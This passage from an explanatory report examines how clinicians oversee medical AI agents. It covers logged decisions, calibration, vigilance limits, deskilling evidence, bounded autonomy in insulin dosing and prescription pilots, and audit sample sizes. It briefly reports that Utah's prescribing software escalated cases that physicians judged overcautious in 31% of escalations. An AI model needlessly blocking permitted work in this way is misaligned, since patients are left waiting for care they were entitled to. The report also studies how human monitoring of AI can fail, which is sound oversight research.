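3. A separate program, the controller, carries out the most probable action. If that action is to order laboratory tests, for instance, the model answers further questions about which ones, and the controller orders a test if its probability is at least 0.5.
4. The software adds the results to the evidence and begins another round. The rounds normally end when making a final diagnosis becomes the most probable action.
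5. The model chooses treatments in the same way, and the software checks proposed drugs for problems with allergies or kidney function.
6. A clinician can then approve, change or reject the proposed order.

At each step, the system logs the question, the available evidence, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. The log is more reliable than a written rationale in one respect, because the recorded probability determines the action. But it does not show why the model produced that probability.

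In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, Decision2Care put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and the probability of a clot in the lung at 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan, which led to the correct diagnosis. A reviewer could see both the initial mistake and the result that corrected it.

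Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on records of 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for MIRA-v2, a later version of MIRA, depending on the language model MIRA-v2 used. A typical case took Decision2Care 2.2 seconds and MIRA-v2 more than 90. Among patients with one of seven diseases whom both systems diagnosed correctly, 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care doctors documented on the first day.

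The system's speed makes it practical to remove a result and rerun the decision. In 37 pancreatitis cases, removing two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of evidence had no effect. Experiments like this show what the system relied on without requiring an explanation from it.

The fixed options prevent the system from inventing a test, but they also limit it to the choices its designers included. The log cannot contain options the designers left out or findings the agent never gathered.

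No clinician used the record to approve, change or reject an order in this evaluation. Bao and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to find out how clinicians use the record, whether and when it changes their decisions, how much the review costs and whether patients benefit. The researchers would also need to test the system's confidence ratings and thresholds on the patients it would serve.

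### Detecting an error in time

Decision2Care's confidence scores can help direct a doctor's attention. With a threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases and flagged the other 277 for review. The flagged cases contained 67 of its 71 errors, so about one in four of them was wrong. This is much more useful than AMIE's confidence was in Boston, but the doctor would still have to read half the cases and recognise the errors.

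In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help physicians check the answers of CORA, an agent that searches medical texts and cites passages to support what it says. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own.

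Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The citations were also informative, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and 65.8% of those where they did not.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who found no supporting citation kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A log can show that the agent retrieved a passage, but the reader still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim or only discusses the same disease.

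These numbers are small, and cause and effect may partly run the other way. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not vary the quality of citations experimentally.

Other research suggests that explanations make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that explanations affect how much weight clinicians give to advice but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The same paper cites evidence that experienced physicians resist wrong advice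 better than lay people do.

A visible warning may not change people's decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that assessed both photographs and specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more accurate. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Doctors know far more about their work than most people know about car prices, but they too might overlook conflicting findings in an agent's record.

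There is also some evidence that visible steps help clinicians catch errors. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a user study in which nephrology and obstetrics clinicians quickly noticed errors when the system's visible logic was medically implausible. This is compatible with the CORA results, because showing the steps can expose reasoning that looks wrong and also make a well-presented mistake more convincing. Doctors most need help with well-presented mistakes, so a hospital should test whether the record helps them catch plausible errors as well as obvious ones.

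### Reconstructing an error afterwards

Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians review a missed diagnosis to find out what people knew at each stage. A log of an agent's actions is well suited to this kind of review. Bao and colleagues examined the four errors that Decision2Care made with high confidence and traced each to a single imaging report. Its confidence was between 0.23 and 0.47 before the report and rose to at least 0.72 after it. When they removed the report from each case and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four answers became correct.

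The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report listed findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and Decision2Care adopted that diagnosis. It had not ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the test result from the hospital's records did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the system's confidence enough that the case went to a clinician. A hospital could use this finding to change the rules for ordering the test.

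The researchers already knew the recorded diagnoses, so they knew which four cases to investigate. During care, these cases would have looked like the other 265 that the system was confident about. A log can therefore be very useful for explaining mistakes after they are found but do little to prevent the first one.

Reconstructing an agent's steps also depends on keeping the evidence, the software and the exact version of the model. Chanda and colleagues ran their physician study with a model that a clinic could host itself, partly because the clinic could then keep a fixed version. Yan and colleagues chose o3 over newer models because the newer ones hid their tool calls and intermediate steps from users. A vendor's update could therefore make an agent much harder to check, so a hospital that needs a record of the agent's steps for safety reviews or legal disputes should secure access to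 it before adopting the system.

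## What supervising agents does to workload and clinical skill

A record of an agent's steps helps only if somebody reads it and knows enough to disagree. As agents take over more of the inquiry, clinicians spend a larger share of their work reading and checking, and get less practice at the work the agents now do. Nobody appears to have measured yet how supervising a diagnostic agent affects a doctor's skills. The best evidence from real care concerns simpler tools, mainly software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews, experiments and older research on industrial plants and aircraft.

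### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators who used to run the process by hand. These operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires more skill than the old job did, because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

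The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An overseer who first opens the chest pain patient's file when the agent asks for help has had no such preparation. A doctor who had taken the history would already know how the pain began and how ill the patient looked.

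An industrial plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This conclusion is too strong for much of medicine, where a doctor can examine the patient, wait a day or ask a colleague. It fits better when the overseer has only the agent's file and a few minutes.

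*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) applies the argument to agents, whose output may depend on hundreds of model steps that the user never sees. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do. Bainbridge reported the same concern about plants monitored by former manual operators. Kantor's short commentary offers no data on whether oversight has begun to decline.

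### What clinicians expect of the new job

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants mostly described what they expected from agents, because German hospitals do not yet routinely use comparable systems. The interviews therefore cannot show how agents affect workload or stress.

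Both professions looked forward to less documentation, scheduling and coordination, and to more time with patients. They also expected to spend some of that time checking the system. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Mache and colleagues describe a "second-order workload" of monitoring the system, correcting it and dealing with cases it cannot handle. Another nurse worried that she would never be finished, because the system would keep running in the background after her tasks were done.

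Participants expected to remain responsible for whatever they delegated. Physicians talked mostly about answering for a bad outcome, while nurses talked more about having to notice the problem and step in, since the patient would come to them and not to the software.

They were readier to hand over appointments and paperwork than decisions that involve risk or judgement. Much of the relief they hoped for would therefore come from administrative agents, while diagnostic agents would do the work they most wanted to check. Some measured evidence on simpler tools is consistent with this. Mache and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which software that drafts notes from the consultation reduced cognitive workload, while results for diagnostic AI and decision support were mixed. This may be partly because a clinician who was in the room can check a note from memory.

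The participants were volunteers, and all of them heard a standard description of agentic AI before the interview, which may have shaped their answers.

### Four errors in ten hours

Suppose, for illustration, that agents handle 200 cases a day and an overseer spends three minutes reviewing each. The review would take ten hours, not counting time spent correcting errors. If 2% of the cases contained an error, the overseer would have to find four faulty cases among the 200.

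Three minutes per review may be optimistic for diagnosis, since g-AMIE's overseers saved only about 40% of the time a full text consultation took. Reducing each review to one minute would cut the total to three hours and twenty minutes, but would leave little time to read a transcript. Reading only a sample of cases would also save time, but the hospital would no longer be approving every case.

On average, the overseer in this example encounters an error every two and a half hours. If the errors fall at random, about 82% of half-hour periods contain none. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

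Long experience with a reliable system makes the problem worse. An overseer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time and might not hear about the four mistakes for weeks. Requiring the overseer to record each check may not help much. Bainbridge observed that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a 2026 position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, describes a related effect called "operator's dropout", in which people who do not have to stay engaged come to rely too much on the system and make more errors.

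Reading cases is more absorbing than watching a dial, so Mackworth's half hour is not a precise limit for a doctor. Breast screening is a closer comparison, with evidence from real care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. In the standard double-reading group, radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening caught about 74% of the cancers that came to light by the next round. Some of the rest were probably not visible at the time. Trained people can evidently find rare targets, but in this service each mammogram was read twice and missed cancers could be counted.

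A more accurate agent would make the overseer's task harder. If its error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the overseer would still need ten hours to read the day's 200 cases, but would find at most one error on an average day.

### Whether doctors lose skills they stop using

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. Once introduced, the software was on some days and off others.

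Unaided detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The centres were also busier in the later period, when they performed 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload might explain the result. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether they were rushing. The largest falls also came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as regression to the mean would predict.

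With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done unaided a few months earlier, although trials of such software have found an average gain of about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because deskilling had lowered the rate in the comparison groups. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas would produce the same pattern, so it is harder to attribute the whole decline to AI.

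Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues discount an effect of time because, they argue, doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. The same argument counts against a real loss of skill in three months. They also propose a loss of attention or motivation, which seems more plausible and might be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, though the study was too small to rule out a difference that mattered to patients. Replying to letters, the researchers called the study hypothesis-generating.

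A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

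| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial was prospective and recorded more about each examination, but it does not rule out deskilling. The experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, by a rough calculation from the trial's confidence interval. Their detection did not improve while the AI was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial would also have missed a decline confined to polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

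Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found a similar result at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched patients.

Deskilling remains possible but unproven after these three studies, even for the one task researchers have examined closely. All three measured whether a doctor could spot something on a screen, and none tested whether doctors can still take a history or build a differential diagnosis after months of supervising software that does both.

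### Doctors who learn with the system switched on

Supervising AI agents may erode skills that doctors already have and keep trainees from acquiring them at all. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that trainees lose the chance to repeat a task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they learned. Junior doctors normally learn diagnosis by committing to an explanation and finding out from a test or a senior colleague that they overlooked something. If an agent takes the history and lists the possible diagnoses, trainees may see many good lists without making the wrong guesses that feedback would correct.

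The studies provide little evidence about inexperienced clinicians, who cause the most concern. The Polish endoscopists averaged more than 27 years of experience, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. Even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

The Norwegian results are still the nearest thing to a test. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The doctors' detection rate without AI was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the examinations. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting gain or loss. Still, the result gives training programmes a reason to assess junior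 doctors with the system off, because their performance with it on may be a poor measure of what they have learned.

### The case for letting some skills lapse

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this with calculators and autopilot. Few people would want doctors to keep practising a task that a machine does reliably if the practice takes time away from patients.

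MASAI is the best evidence for this view from real care. With AI support, the screen-reading workload fell by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. However, the trial measured what radiologists and AI achieved together and did not test how well the radiologists would read without AI.

AI might also teach doctors by showing them what they overlooked. In the Japanese study, endoscopists with high initial detection rates improved even in the rooms without AI, perhaps because they had learned from it. But the hospital had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so these endoscopists might have improved without it.

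The attention that AI frees can also go to the wrong findings. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the AI group. The letter suggests that the software drew doctors' attention to trivial growths. The comparison was not randomised, and a large cancer is hard to overlook, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching did not capture. If the letter's explanation is right, though, an agent that highlights some findings could make the doctor supervising it less likely to see others.

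Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need if automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Misleading automation is the hardest of these to prepare for. Staff know they must take over when a system goes down, but when it gives a plausible wrong answer, someone first has to recognise the error. In diagnosis, that takes much of the skill the agent was supposed to replace.

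### What an overseer must still be able to do

The chest pain case gives a rough idea of which skills an overseer needs and which they can do without. If the agent has settled on a heart attack, the overseer needs to think of a torn aorta even if the agent hasn't listed it, know which scan would show it, and be able to ask the patient how the pain began. They also need to recognise a patient who looks sicker than the file suggests. They probably don't need to calculate a risk score by hand or remember every drug dose, because other software or a pharmacist can check those. An overseer also needs to know how this agent tends to fail, which general clinical experience doesn't teach.

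The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors had completed 20 hours of training, which suggests that a course on AI will not be enough to keep these skills. The most common proposal is regular work with the system switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for practising doctors in one letter, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees in another. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible.

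None of them reports a trial of this remedy in diagnosis, and the indirect evidence from the colonoscopy studies is mixed. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection fell. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not fall. If the Polish decline was real and AI caused it, turning the software off about half the time did not prevent it. Deliberate practice, in which doctors find out afterwards what they missed, might work better. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could also test this kind of practice.

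Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible but requires many cases. A department would need roughly 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It could monitor its doctors as a group, but detecting a decline in a single doctor would take much longer.

Planted errors could test overseers more quickly. If a hospital added ten faulty practice cases to the 200 in the earlier example, the share of cases with an error would rise from 2% to 6.7%, and reading the added cases would take half an hour. The hospital would also learn what share of errors its overseers catch. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling overseers that some cases are tests might avoid this, though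 they might then search for planted errors and overlook other kinds.

Unaided practice may also lead to worse care for patients where a system improves diagnosis. Practising on past cases avoids this risk, but somebody has already taken the history in those cases, so they cannot train the doctor to notice what an agent failed to ask.

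## Letting the system act alone within limits set by clinicians

Having a doctor review every case is slow, and in simulations the doctor's changes did not always help. A hospital can instead give the system bounded autonomy, which lets it handle certain cases without a doctor's approval, within limits that people set in advance.

In insulin treatment, for example, a clinician might let software raise a patient's nightly dose by 2 units every three days for as long as the morning blood sugar stays above 130, up to a maximum of 40 units. If a reading falls below 70, the software must stop raising the dose and tell the patient to contact the clinic. (These figures are invented.) The clinician has chosen the task, the target, the upper limit, the condition for stopping and the rule for escalating the case to a human. They now control a policy that covers many decisions, so they will not see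 each change of dose.

A clinician can take time to think through a policy, which is rarely possible for the fortieth case of the day. But the software will repeat any mistake in the policy. For example, if the target is too low for a frail patient, the software will keep working toward it.

Limits are harder to set for diagnosis. A patient on insulin already has a diagnosis, so the clinician knows that the policy applies, but when a patient first reports chest pain, nobody knows yet whether the case is routine. *RCR*, AuntMinnieEurope's report from a radiology conference, gives an example from Panagiotis Kouvaros, a researcher at the company Safe Intelligence. A triage agent correctly flags a textbook description of a heart attack as urgent, but when the patient words it differently, the agent can classify the same case as a low-urgency muscle complaint. The rule that sends suspected heart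 attacks to a doctor then never applies, because the agent doesn't suspect one.

This may be why the least supervised systems have narrow jobs. In Portugal, an agent called UpHill has triaged more than 40,000 patients through the national health hotline, but nurses review its decisions.

### Software that reads one kind of image

The diabetic retinopathy program that researchers evaluated in primary care in 2018 stays within its limits because it only looks for signs of the disease in photographs of the retina. It cannot question the patient or order another test. People control it by deciding which patients to photograph and what happens after each result. Such software is becoming an ordinary medical service. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, proposed in July 2026 to move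 retinal imaging AI to a new payment category for software in 2027.

ChestLink, made by Oxipit, is also fixed. If it classifies a chest X-ray as normal, it reports the X-ray without a radiologist, and it leaves the others to radiologists. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, calls ChestLink the first autonomous medical imaging AI with European certification. The commentary gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.9% and says it reports 36.4% of normal cases by itself.

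Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 600 normal and 400 abnormal. At those rates, ChestLink would clear about 218 of the normal ones. If sensitivity here means the share of abnormal X-rays that it declines to clear, it would also wrongly clear about 0.4 abnormal X-rays per 1,000 taken, or roughly one in every 550 it clears. Radiologists would still read nearly 800 of the 1,000. The software is safe to the extent that it passes doubtful X-rays to radiologists, so its designers have given up much of the possible saving in work.

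These figures are second-hand. For ChestLink, the commentary cites a 2023 study that estimated the clinical impact of autonomous reporting. A hospital would learn more from a department that had let the software issue reports and then tracked the patients' outcomes.

Engineers can also test image readers, but not agents, with formal verification. Kouvaros's laboratory uses this method to prove mathematically that a model's output stays the same across a defined range of changes to an image, such as changes in brightness or noise. The proof requires a limited set of possible inputs. No such proof is available for agents, because they retrieve outside information, keep track of long tasks and behave differently from one run to the next. The laboratory instead tests agents on difficult cases built from clinical protocols and decision rules. These tests can reveal failures but cannot rule out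 others.

### Insulin doses inside a clinician's plan

UpDoc adapts to the patient more than the image readers do, although it makes treatment decisions, not diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it is for adults already diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood sugar targets. The clinician also sets safety instructions for readings that are too high or low but not an emergency. As the physician Rajiva Gupta explains in the Hindustan Times, the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

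Patients tell UpDoc their readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by speaking or typing, and a language model handles the conversation. The dose comes from a calculation based on the clinician's settings. Under the FDA summary, later versions must keep this calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc therefore adapts within the case by adjusting the dose to the patient's readings, but it cannot develop a new way of choosing doses. The conversation is less predictable, and if the system records the wrong reading, a correct calculation will still produce a bad dose.

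The clearance provides little evidence about how well patients do. The FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older product, the d-Nav System. Its summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and describes only usability studies, software testing and risk analysis. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health were among the first to deploy the system. It cited an earlier trial led by its founders at Stanford but gave no results from the deployments.

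A newer product, MODI, still works within limits, but its developer sets more of them, leaving fewer to clinicians. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026), a company announcement from September, says that MODI uses continuous glucose monitor data to recommend doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes, and that clinicians do not have to configure the initial insulin settings or approve each change.

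### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing is a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot covered 190 common medicines and excluded injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD. Doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software would handle that class alone. In October, however, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy.

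Doctronic's software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in the patient's health. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. Renewal is a treatment decision that includes a small diagnostic one, because somebody has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension, arguing similarly that renewals require reassessment. State officials refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every case. They later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

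TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from real patients in the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

For every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions when a physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. It also sent about 87 patients to a physician unnecessarily. Many of the missing results might have been normal, so the 65 renewals would not necessarily have been harmful. But if Utah removed the physician, such prescriptions would be renewed without that information, so the state needs to know what happened to those patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill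 pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic had also told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals, which are a different task. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026), a theoretical preprint, argues more generally that a system's success at diagnosis does not justify trusting the actions it takes afterwards, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to an unsafe order.

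Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions. Expect Fitness comes closer to diagnosis, since its software uses a questionnaire to assign diagnostic codes to women with pelvic floor problems. It then drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs of the face and can write first-time prescriptions for eight creams and gels.

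Nolla's agreement has the clearest plan for reducing supervision. According to HealthDay, physicians must approve every prescription in advance until the app has treated 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly to 400 more, and physicians review its decisions weekly. After that, they check a sample of at least 10% each month. To advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug. Doctronic's 91% agreement is below that threshold, although the two pilots measure agreement on different tasks.

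### When review is worth its cost

A hospital that wants to withdraw supervision needs some way to decide when a review is no longer worth a doctor's time. Review has a benefit only when the system is wrong, the reviewer corrects the mistake, and the mistake would have done harm. It is worth its cost if:

*e* × *d* × *H* > *R*

Here *e* is the probability that the system is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, *H* is the harm the error would cause, and *R* is the burden of the review, in the same units as the harm.

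Suppose that an error causes 1,000 units of harm, reviewers correct half of all errors, and each review imposes a burden equivalent to 5 units of harm. Review is then worthwhile only if the system is wrong in more than 1% of cases. At an error rate of 2%, a review prevents 10 units of harm on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000), but at 0.5% it prevents only 2.5.

The harm from an error matters as much as the error rate. If the worst likely result is a rash, counted as 20 units of harm, a review at a 2% error rate prevents 0.2 units. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, defends his app on these grounds, because its creams and gels mostly risk redness, dryness or peeling. The risk of missing a tear in the aorta would justify reviewing a far more accurate system. As with the penalty for a missed clot, somebody has to choose these numbers, and the choice may determine whether a review is justified.

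The sum should also include the reviewer's own mistakes, since doctors sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The test may fail because the system is rarely wrong or because the reviewer cannot detect its errors, either of which makes the left side small. Errors can go undetected when, for instance, the agent never asked the question that would have revealed them. Review is then a waste of time but the system is still dangerous, so the hospital should narrow the system's limits or find another source of evidence.

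#### How poor calibration defeats the rule

The rule is most useful when a hospital can apply it to individual cases and have doctors review the ones the system is unsure about. This requires the system to be well calibrated, meaning that it is wrong in about 2% of the cases to which it assigns a 2% chance of error.

The table compares two hypothetical systems that each make 145 errors in 10,000 cases and label 9,000 of those cases as safe and 1,000 as doubtful. One system's confidence is accurate, while the other's is unrelated to whether it is right.

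| Cases | Error rate the system states | Errors if its confidence is accurate | Errors if its confidence is meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 labelled safe | 0.5% | 45 | about 130 |
| 1,000 labelled doubtful | 10% | 100 | about 15 |

If the system's confidence is accurate, doctors who review only the doubtful cases correct about 50 errors. These reviews prevent 50,000 units of harm and cost 5,000. If its confidence is meaningless, the same reviews correct about 7 errors, and about 130 go uncorrected in the cases nobody reads. The true error rate among the "safe" cases is about 1.5%, so the rule would have recommended reviewing them too. Overall accuracy is the same in both situations, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice the difference.

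In Boston, AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy. Decision2Care did much better on old hospital records, with 4 errors (about 1.5%) among the 269 cases it was confident about. At the invented costs used here, that error rate is still high enough that a doctor should read those cases.

### What a random audit can establish

People can audit a system that acts alone by checking a random sample of its cases afterwards. If auditors find no serious error in 300 sampled cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb used for the Boston safety stops. To lower this limit to 0.1%, they would need 3,000 cases without a serious error.

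The sample has to be random, and the auditors have to be able to recognise errors. If they recognise only half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 2%. An auditor who reads only the agent's own file has the same problem as any other overseer, and may need to telephone the patient or check what happened later.

The early phases can test Nolla's hard-stop requirement only weakly. If 5% of applicants should not receive the drug, the first 100 patients would include about five such people. An app that recognised all five could still miss up to 45% of such people in the long run. If it recognised all of the roughly 25 among the first 500 patients, that upper limit would fall to about 11%. Presenting the app with many fictitious patients who should be refused would test the requirement faster.

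The monthly checks also accumulate slowly. If Nolla wrote 500 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 50 of them, they would need six months to check 300 and five years to check 3,000. A serious error that happened once in a month would have a 90% chance of being outside the sample. Even if the physicians found it, the patient would already have the medicine.

Slow audits are a particular problem for software that changes. A material update, such as a new language model, can invalidate the evidence from earlier cases. If Nolla updated its app every month, only 50 cases would be audited for each version, and even if none contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 6%. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) adds that the patients can change too, as they did in emergency departments after the COVID-19 pandemic.

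It would be sensible to tie supervision to the version of the system. After a material update, physicians would go back to approving cases in advance until the new version had its own track record. This would also discourage updates with little clinical value. There is commercial pressure in the other direction, which Michelle Mello of Stanford calls "scope creep". Once a health service has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. Even UpDoc's tightly controlled design includes an agreed plan for changes that lets the company raise the maximum dose a clinician can set, if the new version passes its tests.

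### Autonomous doctors or AI teammates

Supporters of autonomy think it will give more people access to care. In Utah, Nolla's app costs about $5 a month during the pilot and the custom-mixed medicines cost about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. DreaMed says many patients go months between insulin adjustments. For people who would otherwise wait or go without, it may be more relevant to compare the software with no treatment.

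In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and colleagues argue that human involvement can lower accuracy. They write that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from the patient, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than humans alone, it will also be better than humans and AI together, because people who step in to correct it will do more harm than good. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills. According to Epocrates, they anticipate autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030 and call their conclusion "unsettling" but probable.

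Several findings support part of the case for letting the system act alone. In vignette studies, clinicians with AI have often done worse than the AI alone, and overseers worsened g-AMIE's list of diagnoses more often than they improved it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a *BMJ* digital health journal, accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. But it compares these studies to licensing examinations, which do not cover the breadth of clinical practice.

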